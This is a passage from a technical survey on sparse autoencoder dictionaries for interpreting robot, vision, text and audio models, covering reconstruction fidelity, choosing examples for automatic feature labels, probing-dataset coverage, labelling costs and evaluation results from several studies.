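Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, measured the damage from averaging on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. They trained one group of dictionaries on separate tokens and another on averages over tokens. Then they ran the policy with the rebuilt activations in place of the originals, copying the rebuilt average to all 50 positions. The unaltered policy succeeded in 89.9 per cent of its attempts. Success fell to 81.3 per cent with the dictionaries trained on separate tokens and to 3.3 per cent with those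 trained on averages, although the latter explained more than 95 per cent of the variance. Averaging therefore accounts for about 78 percentage points of the drop.

A good reconstruction can still be useless. Suppose an activation is (1, 0.2) while the arm approaches a cup and (1, −0.2) while it lets go. Reconstructing both as their average, (1, 0), keeps 96 per cent of their squared length but loses the second number, which was the only difference between approaching and letting go.

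The effect varies widely between policies. The table gives the rates of success that Grant and colleagues found for five VLAs:

| Policy | Unaltered | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Three of the five models seem to tolerate averaging, and X-VLA does much better with it. Grant and colleagues think the action tokens in these models carry nearly the same information at every position. The results for X-VLA and GR00T are less certain than they look because the paper describes them inconsistently. It states that every averaged figure comes from replacing the activation outright, but in single matched tests, outright replacement gave success rates of only 3.3 per cent on X-VLA and 2.0 per cent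 on GR00T. The introduction also says that averaging works on these two models only if the original activation stays in place.

Keeping the original activations and adding only the change made by an edit is also the obvious remedy for the models that fail. In one setting, it raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with an averaged dictionary from zero to 73 per cent. Grant and colleagues did not try it on pi-0.5. This remedy protects the robot's behaviour because the original activations carry the missing detail to the next layer. The dictionary still lacks that detail, so anyone looking in it for a feature that marks the moment of release would not find one.

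Averaging can also be harmless in one part of a policy and harmful in another. In the PaliGemma stream of pi-0.5, dictionaries trained on averages kept the success rate at 60 to 85 per cent in the last four layers but reduced it to zero in most of the earlier ones. On X-VLA, Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and tried to restore the goal by editing the language stream's activations. The edit worked in 54 of 90 attempts when it followed a reconstruction from separate tokens, but in only 2 of 90 when the reconstruction used averages. Researchers can't know in advance that averaging is harmless, and to test it they have to train both kinds of dictionary.

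Even without averaging, variance explained, the usual measure of a dictionary's quality, can be misleading. Jin and colleagues' dictionaries for layer 16 of OpenVLA explained 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the robot never succeeded when it acted on their reconstructions. OpenVLA picks each of its seven action tokens from 256 possible values, so a tiny error can make it pick the wrong one, and the errors build up as the robot moves. Jin and colleagues therefore tested every dictionary with 100 attempts, ten at each task. A text dictionary doesn't need testing on a robot or in a simulator, so this check is another part of F that grows when the model acts.

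### Why one policy needs many dictionaries

A dictionary describes the activations at one place in a network. A direction that has a meaning in one layer may have none in the next, so Gemma Scope also has separate dictionaries for each layer and for three sites within it. A robot policy needs separate dictionaries for each stream as well. In pi-0.5, PaliGemma's activations are 2,048 numbers wide and the action expert's are 1,024, so one SAE of the usual kind couldn't take both as input.

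Jin and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each combination of stream, layer and task suite (a group of ten related tasks). They chose four layers in each of the two pi-0.5 streams and four in OpenVLA, which makes 48 dictionaries across the four suites. At a few GPU-hours each, training all 48 would take roughly 100 to 200 GPU-hours. Covering all 18 layers of both pi-0.5 streams for each suite would require 144 dictionaries, not counting any for OpenVLA.

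Separate dictionaries for each suite may be unnecessary. Grant and colleagues trained 72 dictionaries for pi-0.5, one for each combination of 18 layers, two streams and both ways of treating tokens, and none was specific to a suite. The dictionaries that treated tokens separately still preserved most of the policy's success. The case for a new dictionary is stronger when the robot and its surroundings change. At the first layer of X-VLA, a dictionary trained on LIBERO explained 99 per cent of the variance on LIBERO but only 34 per cent on tasks with a different robot arm, the WidowX. By the middle layers, the LIBERO dictionaries did no better on the WidowX tasks than guessing the average activation every time.

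More dictionaries also mean more features to label, though fewer than the dictionaries' sizes suggest. Jin and colleagues gave each OpenVLA dictionary 32,768 features, but at layer 16 only about 3 per cent, or roughly 1,000, were alive. In the sixth layer of the pi-0.5 action expert, about 150 of 1,024 features were ever active.

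## Choosing the examples that define a feature

A feature may be active on thousands of passages, pictures or recordings, but the explainer usually sees between four and forty of them. If those examples leave out part of what the feature responds to, the label will too. If they share something irrelevant, such as a blue background, the label may well include it. Choosing examples takes little computation once the feature values are stored, yet it can matter more than the choice of explainer.

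In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much a label's score depends on the passages used to write it. They studied text features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each feature, they took the 100 passages on which it is most active, drew ten at random, and had a model write and score a label. They did this five times per feature and calculated the consistency of the scores, which is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the scores are noise. For detection, the test in which a scorer picks out the passages that should activate the feature, consistency was 0.18 on Pythia and 0.07 on Apertus. When they kept the passages fixed and switched the explainer from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o mini, consistency was 0.75 on Pythia and 0.85 on Apertus. Those two explainers are about equally capable, so a much stronger one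 might have made more difference. Labels from different draws were also similar in meaning according to an automatic measure, which suggests that some of the noise came from the scoring.

### Strong examples or the whole range

The simplest rule is to show the explainer the examples that activate the feature most strongly. In 2024, EleutherAI compared this with several alternatives, including sampling from the top 200 passages and sampling from every passage that activated the feature. Labels based on the strongest examples were narrow and did worse on passages where the feature was weakly active.

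Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B. The passages that most strongly activate it mention buffers in chemistry, in computing and as physical barriers, so a label based on them described things that separate or protect. This label scored 74 per cent on detection. The weaker passages also include "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. A label based on the whole range covered these too and scored 93 per cent.

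Sampling the whole range can also hide a pattern. Another feature responds to food, often leftovers. The explainer's label based on the strongest passages captured this and scored 89 per cent. Its label based on a random sample was a vague description of prepositions, articles and words for possession, and scored 54 per cent, barely better than guessing.

The average difference across more than 500 features is small. The table gives Paulo and colleagues' median scores. Fuzzing tests whether a label picks out the right tokens, and the embedding test compares numerical summaries of the label and the passages.

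| Passages shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all active passages | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The test passages came evenly from the whole activation range, which favours labels written from that same range. A reader interested only in strong activations could reasonably prefer the narrow label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a pipeline that mixes the two approaches, showing the explainer up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the range.

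Showing more examples helps up to a point. Paulo and colleagues raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74 by going from 10 passages to 40, but it slipped to 0.73 at 60. For text, the extra passages are cheap. At the Gemini 4 Neon prices used earlier, going from 10 to 40 default-resolution images would raise the price of a million labels from about $35,000 to $136,000. That is a lot to pay for a gain of 0.03, and images might not gain even that much.

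### Counterexamples from similar features

Examples that activate a feature may share several properties, and the explainer has to guess which one the feature represents. In photographs of birds, for instance, a colour and a texture often occupy the same patches. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested how much counterexamples help. They gave a model some evidence about a feature, then showed it two new photographs and asked which one activates the feature more. The two photographs were more alike than 99 per cent of random pairs, so the model couldn't rely on obvious differences.

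When given only the images that activated a feature most strongly, the model was right 66.3 per cent of the time on features from the vision network DINOv3 and a set of bird photographs. Adding images with low activation raised this to 73.0 per cent. Accuracy improved in all eight combinations of dataset and network that Gu and colleagues tried, by between 1.7 and 6.9 percentage points. The gains were smallest on ImageNet, whose categories are easier to tell apart. In a trial of written labels for 200 features, accuracy rose from 62.9 to 67.3 per cent when the explainer was also given the low-activation images.

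Harder counterexamples come from similar features. EleutherAI proposed comparing the directions that two features have in the decoder, using the cosine similarity

cos(i, j) = (dᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the two directions. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the hexagon example, neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.5. Researchers pick the features most similar to the one they are studying, then collect passages on which a similar feature is active and the studied one is off.

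Suppose one feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and a similar feature responds to "stop" in "bus stop". Passages about bus stops would show that the label "stop" is too broad for the first feature, because they contain the word but don't activate the feature. Random passages would rarely show this. If one passage in 1,000 contains "stop", a set of 20 random passages has only about a 2 per cent chance of including the word.

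Similar features are often active together, however, and a passage that activates two of them is not a counterexample for either. EleutherAI had not fully solved this problem and reported its results in an appendix. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests labels using only passages on which the studied feature is inactive, up to 50 per feature, alongside 50 random ones. An obvious next step would be to show some of these passages to the explainer as well.

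Newly written passages can also expose a faulty label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 on the usual tests but which stayed inactive on text that a language model wrote to match. Three of them may have stayed inactive because the new passages began with the words meant to activate the feature. The labels for the other five may omit a condition that the feature needs.

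### One score for a whole image or clip

Researchers can rank short passages by the feature's strongest activation in each. An image or a recording has many more positions, and the rule for combining their activations into one score affects which examples rank highest.

Zhang and colleagues averaged each feature over the 576 patches of an image and gave the explainer the five images with the highest averages. This rule favours properties that cover much of the image. If a feature has a value of 20 on one patch and zero elsewhere, its average is 0.03, while a value of 0.5 on 100 patches gives an average of 0.09. The explainer could therefore receive five images with a faint, widespread response and none with the small object that activates the feature most strongly.

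*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks individual patches and keeps the top 50, along with the pictures they came from. This method seems better suited to small parts, and the features the paper studies closely include landing gear, cockpits and the struts of biplanes. But several of the 50 patches can come from the same aircraft, so they may show far fewer than 50 separate cases.

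Sound poses a similar problem over time. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, short for Audio Retrieve and Describe, argue that a single audio token is often too brief to hold a complete sound, so a high average may come from a meaningless burst. They multiply the mean activation by coverage, the share of the clip's tokens on which the feature is active:

μ = (1/T) × Σ zₜ

c = (number of tokens with zₜ > 0) / T

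r = μ × c

Here T is the number of tokens in the clip, zₜ is the feature's value on token t, and r is the representativeness score. Suppose that three clips have ten tokens each:

| Clip | Feature values | Mean μ | Coverage c | Product r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 on one token, 0 on nine | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| B | 1 on eight tokens, 0 on two | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.1 on all ten tokens | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

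Clip A ranks above clip B by the mean but below it by the product. Clip C would rank first by coverage alone, although the feature is barely active there.

Faisal and colleagues compared the rules on Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. They took the four highest-ranked clips for each feature, used other models to turn them into a label, and compared the labels with the reference descriptions for a test set of 10,231 sounds. A label counted as correct if its similarity to a reference was above 0.7. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high.

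| Rule for choosing clips | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Mean activation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Coverage | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Mean × coverage | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Better examples may not explain all of the product's large advantage. Faisal and colleagues labelled only the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike and most distinct from their bottom clips. Changing the rule for choosing clips changes those clips, so it can also change which features the researchers label.

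The product also counts the fraction of the clip in which the feature is active twice. If a feature has an average value of a while it is active, then μ = a × c and r = a × c². For a feature that responds to a door slamming, the same slam on one token scores 100 times higher in a clip of four tokens than in a clip of 40. The explainer would mostly receive very short clips, even if longer ones contained clearer slams. A rule that suits speech or music may therefore work badly for brief events, such as a robot's grasp, which takes up a small part of a rollout.

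### What the dataset leaves out

No ranking rule can find a property that is missing from the data, and if the property is missing from the dictionary's training data, there may be no feature to label. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes this problem in the small chat model Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Earlier research had found a direction in chat models' activations that is linked to refusing requests. A dictionary trained on web text could not reconstruct this direction from a few interpretable features, but one trained on chat data could.

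A dictionary for images and text needs a balanced sample of both. A picture with 576 patches and a 64-token caption supplies nine image activations for every text activation, so text would make up only a tenth of an unadjusted sample. Rajaram and colleagues, who consider this balance essential, trained their dictionaries on 1.2 million captioned images. Even so, the dictionaries did not generalize to multiple-choice questions about pictures. Replacing the model's activations on image tokens with reconstructions lowered its accuracy slightly, and replacing the text activations as well lowered it almost to the level of guessing. The researchers think this is probably because captions with simple instructions differ too much from exam questions.

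The probing dataset may also lack the property a feature responds to, in which case researchers will find no examples of the feature. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 per cent of features were never active in 10 million tokens of web text. With the Pile, a text collection closer to the dictionary's training data, 1 per cent were inactive. Using 1,024 tokens of context instead of 256 also reduced the share of features inactive on the web text from 15 to 5 per cent.

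The choice of text collection has little effect on average scores, but it often changes the scores of individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues found average detection scores between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four collections they tried with Pythia. Yet features that scored well on one collection often scored badly on another, even when both contained general web text. More features were active at least once on the Pile (258) than on Wikipedia (215). Only 143 had ten active passages on the Pile, so requiring ten examples would have excluded nearly half of the features active there.

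Image researchers have often had to use small probing datasets. Zhang and colleagues used only 46,684 images because they had limited computing power. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), a follow-up, uses the first 15 per cent of a standard image dataset, partly for the same reason. This is riskier than taking a random sample, because if the dataset is sorted by source, the first part may leave out whole kinds of picture.

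### How many examples a rare property needs

Suppose that a property occurs in one example out of 10,000 and the explainer needs to see it five times. In n random examples, the expected number of cases is λ = n / 10,000. The chance of at least five is approximately

P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

With 50,000 examples, the expected number of cases, λ, is 5, and the chance of getting at least five is 56 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires about 92,000 examples, whether they are sentences, clips or rollouts. If the explainer needs 40 cases, the same 95 per cent chance requires about 510,000.

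Existing probing datasets differ greatly by this standard. The table counts Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens as 32-token passages, and its robot row uses the 2,000 simulated attempts that Jin and colleagues recorded for each policy.

| Probing dataset | Examples | Expected cases | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (Paulo and colleagues) | 312,500 passages | 31 | Over 99.9% |
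| Sound (Faisal and colleagues) | 118,356 clips | 12 | 99% |
| Images (Zhang and colleagues) | 46,684 images | 4.7 | 50% |
| Robot actions (Jin and colleagues) | 2,000 rollouts | 0.2 | About 2 in a million |

The robot figure may even be too generous, because the formula assumes independent examples, while the rollouts repeat 40 tasks 50 times each. If the property never comes up in those tasks, repeating them more won't produce it.

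Gathering 92,000 text passages takes little effort, since they contain only 3 million tokens. The same number of ten-second audio or video clips would last 256 hours, but researchers can draw on existing collections. If a rollout on a real robot takes ten seconds and a person needs another 30 seconds to reset the scene, 92,000 rollouts take about 1,020 hours, or 128 eight-hour days on one arm. A simulator removes the resets and can run many copies at once, but it can show only situations its designers have built.

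Finding the examples requires no annotation, because they are ranked by feature value. People may still want to annotate the data to check whether a label is right. The estimates below assume that annotators earn $20 an hour, read 240 words a minute, and watch or listen to each clip once.

| 92,000 examples | Human time to collect | Human time to annotate | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages of 32 tokens | Almost none | 150 hours | $3,100 |
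| Existing sound or video clips, 10 seconds | Almost none | 256 hours | $5,100 |
| Real robot rollouts, 10 seconds | 1,020 hours | Included, if the operator takes notes | $20,400 |

The robot figure excludes the cost of the arm, its maintenance and any damage it causes. Models can do much of the annotation for less. At $3 per million tokens, processing all the sound clips would cost about $70, and all the silent video about $190. This saving doesn't apply to the 1,020 hours of operating a real robot.

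Researchers can reduce the number of rollouts they need by staging scenes to make the property more common. If it occurs once in 100 rollouts, about 920 are enough, which takes around ten hours on a real robot arm. But they have to suspect the property before they can stage it, so staging works better for checking a proposed label than for discovering what an unfamiliar feature represents.

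## Labelling image features

Automatic labels for image networks are older than those for language models. In 2017, a method called Network Dissection labelled neurons using pictures in which people had marked, pixel by pixel, where various concepts appear. It named each neuron after the concept whose marked area best matched the area where the neuron was active. Once the pictures were annotated, naming another neuron took little extra work, but the method could find only concepts that people had marked.

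*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods that followed. In 2022, MILAN used a small network to describe the images that most strongly activate a neuron. Later methods used general-purpose language models instead. One of them, MAIA, is an agent that can also generate and edit images to test its guesses. Some methods still use fixed vocabularies. *Sparse CLIP* (2026), for example, names features with words from a list of 98,619.

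### From five images to a label

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper came out in 2024 and appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, used one large multimodal model to label the features of another. The model under study was LLaVA-NeXT, with 8 billion parameters, and the explainer was LLaVA-OneVision, with 72 billion. For each feature, they started from the five images with the highest average activation and took these steps:

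1. Black out every patch on which the feature is inactive.
2. Show the five masked images to the explainer and ask for a short description of what the visible regions have in common. The explainer may reply that it can't produce one.
3. Have a small language model shorten the answer, for example from "The feature activates on the train tracks" to "Train tracks".
4. Give the short label to a segmentation model, which finds the named thing in each image and draws its outline.
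5. Measure how well the outline matches the region where the feature is active.

The measure in the last step is intersection over union (IoU), the same one that Network Dissection used. If A is the set of patches on which the feature is active and B is the set inside the outline, then

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the feature is active on 40 patches, the outline of the train tracks covers 60, and 20 patches are in both. The union contains 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 patches, so the IoU is 20/80, or 0.25. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement.

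A correct label can still get a low score. If the tracks cover 100 patches and the feature is active on 20 of them, the IoU is 0.20 even though the feature responds only to tracks. Zhang and colleagues found several labels that accurately described the active region despite low overlap.

### What the scores show

The table gives the average overlap and a CLIP score for each kind of concept. CLIP is a model that measures how well a text matches an image, and a higher score means a better match. For the random baseline, Zhang and colleagues replaced the five chosen images with five random ones.

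| Kind of concept | Overlap | Overlap, random images | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 0.007 | 24.4 | 18.1 |
| Object | 0.19 | 0.005 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Part | 0.21 | 0.007 | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Material | 0.39 | 0.010 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 0.007 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.005 | 20.3 | 19.6 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.005 | 23.6 | 18.2 |

Overall overlap is forty times the random level, but almost any sensible label would beat that baseline, because a random image seldom contains the named object. The test also uses only the five images that the explainer saw, and none on which the feature is off, so it is poor at catching labels that are too broad. Colour labels do worst on both measures, perhaps partly because segmentation models are better at outlining objects than at outlining everything that is red.

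Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and human experts whether labels fitted the highlighted regions. GPT-4o accepted 89 per cent of 600 cases. The experts, two per case, accepted 75 per cent of 60. With so few cases, the experts' figure could be off by about 11 percentage points either way. The experts' rejection rate of 25 per cent is lower than the 38 per cent that Parkhamchuk and Payne found when they checked text labels by hand, but Parkhamchuk and Payne used stricter criteria.

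Zhang and colleagues reported on only 5,000 of the dictionary's 131,072 features, or just under 4 per cent. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* reran the work on the same features and reported that the original method gave visual labels to only 1,391 of them. The others may respond mainly to text, may never have been active on the cached images, or may have shown no pattern that the explainer could describe.

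A small steering trial gave a weaker result. Zhang and colleagues took 100 features with object labels, showed the model a plain white image and asked what it saw. Steering changed the answer for only 11 features. The other 89 labels may still be right, because the effect of steering depends heavily on the prompt, and other features can suppress it. But as with text, a label that fits the input may not predict the effect of steering. For example, when the researchers steered a feature that responds to pictures of chairs, the model wrote a story about a chairman.

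### Why one patch fits many labels

A word in a sentence already picks out one property of the thing it refers to. "Pug" gives the dog's breed but not its colour, pose or surroundings. A patch from a photograph of a pug shows the animal, its breed, the colour and texture of its fur, and perhaps that it is panting. The dictionaries in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* have separate features for dogs, dogs with their tongues out, and pugs, and one photograph could activate all three.

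Five images are often too few to show which property matters. Imagine a feature that responds to dogs, and ten irrelevant properties, such as grass or a collar, that each appear independently in half of all dog photographs. The chance that at least one of them appears in all five images is

1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)¹⁰ = 0.27

With ten images the chance falls to about 1 per cent, but the explainer has to read twice as many image tokens.

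A single image feature can also respond to more than one thing. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* shows a feature for park benches that is also active on grass, and one for hats that is also active on a black suit. The paper uses a monosemanticity score to measure how similar a feature's examples are. Among features that respond to both images and text, the score was about 0.5 for images and 0.87 for text. The gap may be partly an artefact, because the similarity is computed with another model, which may give texts higher similarity scores than images in general.

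A feature of a vision-language model may also need two labels, one for images and one for text. One feature in the same work responds to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". In a standard dictionary, only about 30 per cent of the features with both labels had consistent ones.

Low-level features for colours, shapes and patterns add to the work. They are strongly active in most images, so they rank above the features a researcher is likely to care about. In one joyful picture, Zhang and colleagues found that the feature for happiness ranked only 78th by activation. To find emotions, they had to search the top 30 to 100 features, whereas earlier work on a language model had looked at the top five. At the Gemini 4 Neon prices used earlier, labelling 78 image features costs about $1.44, and labelling five text features costs about one cent. The difference shrinks as more images are studied,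 because the same low-level features recur and each needs only one label.

### Better labels from the same images

Masking restricts the explainer to the right part of the image, but it can also remove the context needed to recognise what is there. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* kept the masks but also gave the explainer a question and answer about each image. It then used CLIP to rank all the labels by how well they matched each feature's images. The feature's own label came first in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent with the original method.

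Much of this improvement seems to come from leaving out poor labels. The new method produced 602 labels, compared with 1,391 before. Of these, 470 were visual and 132 fit both images and text. If the percentages apply to all of these labels, the number that ranked first rose only from about 209 to about 271. Ranking first may also have been easier with fewer competing labels. Discarding bad labels still helps anyone who has to rely on the rest. A full run on the 5,000 features took about 30 hours on two H100 GPUs, or about 43 GPU-seconds per feature.

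The two-step method discussed earlier, which describes each image before summarising, also labels more features. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, it raised the share of features with a visual or textual label from 66.4 to 98.8 per cent at one layer. For a feature that responds to Big Ben, the explainer given all the masked images together found nothing in common, while the two-step method produced "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire".

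Each attempt costs almost 50% more with two steps than with one. But if the failure rates carried over, each million labels produced would cost about $27,300 with two steps and $27,900 with one. The extra calls would then be worth their cost if the additional labels are correct, but the success rate doesn't measure correctness.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, label features without showing the model any examples. They give a vision-language model a blank white image, add the feature's direction to the activations of its vision encoder, and ask the model what it sees. This needs no probing dataset and only one image per label, but it requires access to the model's internal activations, so it can't be done through a provider that offers only text answers.

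The researchers' comparison on Gemma 3's vision encoder includes a harder test than overlap, in which an image generator draws pictures from the label and the researchers check whether these pictures activate the feature more than random photographs do. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A heatmap leaves the whole image visible and colours the regions where the feature is active.

| What the explainer receives | Overlap | Generated-image test |
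|---|---|---|
| Blank image with steering | 0.211 | 0.675 |
| Top five images, masked | 0.211 | 0.723 |
| Top five images with heatmaps | 0.198 | 0.791 |
| Top five images, masked, with steering | 0.216 | 0.788 |
| Top five images with heatmaps and steering | 0.203 | 0.838 |

Steering alone gives the worst labels on the generated-image test, but it improves labels based on images without extra computation. Overlap barely distinguishes the methods because it stays near 0.2 throughout, while the other score varies widely. Zhang and colleagues found about the same overlap with a different model.

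Heatmaps do well on the generated images, but they leave in distractions. If a feature responds to branches and the top images all show birds on branches, the explainer tends to name the bird. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which steering and top images differed most in overlap. On the encoder of another model, InternVL3, labels from heatmaps named an animal where steering had named a background for 125 of the 300 features, compared with 19 for labels from masks. The rate across a whole dictionary should be lower, because the researchers picked the features with the largest differences. Masks can also hide useful context, so no way of presenting the images seems to be best for every feature.

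### What people can see at a glance

A person can look over a grid of images much faster than they can read a set of text passages, so a wrong label is quicker to notice. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, interpreted features by looking at the images that activated them most. In the vision network DINOv2, they found a feature that was active on pictures of Brazil. Its strongest examples in a standard image collection were lamps, so they rejected "Brazil" as the label.

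Oikarinen and colleagues had people check labels by paying online workers $0.06 to look at 15 images and select those that fitted a label. Even at $7 an hour, $0.06 pays for only about 30 seconds of work, or two seconds per image, compared with about six seconds to read a short text passage. Having two people check 90 images costs $0.72 per label. This is only about twice the cost of the machine test priced earlier, which is about $0.38 for 100 images at default resolution.

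The low price depends on choosing the images well. Having three people check all 50,000 images in the dataset would cost $600 for a single label. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore favoured images that strongly activated the neuron and that a model that is cheap to run judged likely to contain the concept. They also corrected for workers' mistakes, which affected about 13 per cent of answers. The resulting scores should be within about 12 to 16 per cent of the true value on average. Labelling rare breeds or medical images would require experts, who cost more.

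Oikarinen and colleagues' study of 200 neurons in two image networks gives little evidence that expensive explainers produce better labels. The best labels came from a method that picks concepts from a fixed list and uses the full range of activations. Its labels had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activity, against 0.12 for MAIA, which cost between $0.65 and $1.16 per neuron. They attribute the language-model methods' weaker results partly to reliance on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, and expect such methods to do better on SAE features than on neurons. Both language models in the comparison date from 2024, so a current explainer might reverse the result.

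People are less good at predicting how active a feature will be. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the simulation test for text to images. They divided each image into 16 squares, had a model caption every square, and gave the captions to a Gemma model, which wrote a label and used it to predict the activation in each square of other images. They also gave 16 people the same task with the images themselves. Most people correctly identified the two features in the survey as branches and water, but their predictions correlated less well with the real activations:

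| Feature | Gemma | People, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Two features are too few to show that models generally do better. Captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may result from a poor caption rather than a poor feature. They don't necessarily save money either. At up to 100 tokens per caption, five images can take 8,000 tokens, while Google charges 5,600 for five images at default resolution. Captions become cheaper if researchers reuse them for many features.

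Chiaburu and colleagues compared 27 combinations of dictionary type, vision network and dataset, and found that their simulation score did not correlate with the monosemanticity score. A team that chooses a dictionary by one score therefore can't assume that it will do well on the other.

Labels can also go out of date when a dictionary is retrained. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained five dictionaries of 4,096 features on the same activations from SigLIP 2, a model that matches images with text, changing only the random starting point. After they paired the features as well as possible, the average similarity between dictionaries was 0.16, where 1 means identical, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which account for about 99 per cent of all activity. Most labels for common features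 would therefore remain usable after retraining, but many of the other 3,584 features would need new ones.

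## Labelling audio features

Unlike text, speech has a tone of voice as well as words. Faisal and colleagues give the example of "I'm fine", which suggests well-being in a cheerful voice and frustration in an angry one. A feature in an audio model might respond to the words, the anger, the speaker's accent or a door closing in the background, and its label has to identify which.

Marking the active tokens helps less with sound than with text, because each token is so short. In the music generator MusicGen, a token covers about 20 milliseconds. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025) point out in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* that even a handful of these fragments is very hard to interpret. People and explainers need longer clips, which contain much more than the sound that activated the feature.

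### How long listening takes

A listener has to play sounds one after another. Playing four ten-second clips for each of 1,000 features takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. The table compares this with the earlier estimates for reading and viewing, assuming labour costs $20 an hour.

| Four examples for each of 1,000 features | Time per example | Total time | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 1 second | 1 second | 1.1 hours | $22 |
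| Image | 2 seconds | 2.2 hours | $44 |
| Text passage, 32 tokens | 6 seconds | 6.7 hours | $133 |
| Sound, 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 11.1 hours | $222 |

One-second sounds are quicker to check than text, but a rhythm or a change of mood may not fit into a second. The estimates also assume that the listener plays each clip only once and takes no time to think. For each feature, adding four clips that don't activate it would double the time. A model could process the same 4,000 ten-second clips for about $3 at the prices given earlier.

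Singh and colleagues made a similar estimate for one MusicGen dictionary. They assumed 655 usable features and ten clips per feature, which comes to 18 hours of listening. They trained 40 dictionaries, and 4,697 features passed their filter for being neither too rare nor too common. Listening to ten clips of each would take about 130 hours.

### From captions to a label

AR&D, the method of Faisal and colleagues, leaves the listening to models. They applied it to Qwen2-Audio in five steps:

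1. Train a dictionary on the activations of one layer.
2. For each feature, find the four clips that represent it best and the four that represent it least.
3. Keep the 5,000 features with the most coherent top clips.
4. Have an audio model, SeaLLM-Audio-7B, write a detailed caption for each top clip.
5. Give the four captions to Llama 3 70B, which reads only text, and ask what sound they have in common.

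The third step relies on CLAP, a model that turns sounds and texts into vectors so that researchers can measure how alike they are. Each feature gets the score

m = (H − L) / σ

where H is the average similarity among its top clips, L is the average similarity among its bottom clips, and σ measures how much the similarities vary. If H is 0.8, L is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the score is 6. Qwen2-Audio's activations are 4,096 numbers wide and the dictionary has eight times as many features, so the 5,000 it keeps are about 15 per cent of the total. The selection also depends on CLAP. If its vectors contain little information about tone of voice, a feature for anger may score badly because the angry speakers are talking about different things.

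Experts then listened to the top clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts, described them in their own words, and rated the automatic labels from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.29, compared with 2.13 when the pipeline used the layer's raw activations instead of a dictionary. The difference is too large to be chance, but the ratings are weak evidence about the features that the filter removed. The experts also judged each label by the same clips used to generate it, so they could easily have failed to notice when a label was too broad.

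Faisal and colleagues also steered features linked to emotion or gender and had Llama 3 judge whether Qwen2-Audio's answer changed to the target:

| Intended change | Dictionary features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to happy | 75% | 13% |
| Sad to happy | 68% | 8% |
| Happy to angry | 47% | 4% |
| Female to male | 61% | 9% |

The paper attributes the weaker result for anger to a shortage of angry recordings. The emotion test used recordings from IEMOCAP, which was also part of the dictionary's training data, so success might be lower on unfamiliar speech. Still, the results suggest that Qwen2-Audio has features for tone of voice that affect its answers.

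### What captions leave out

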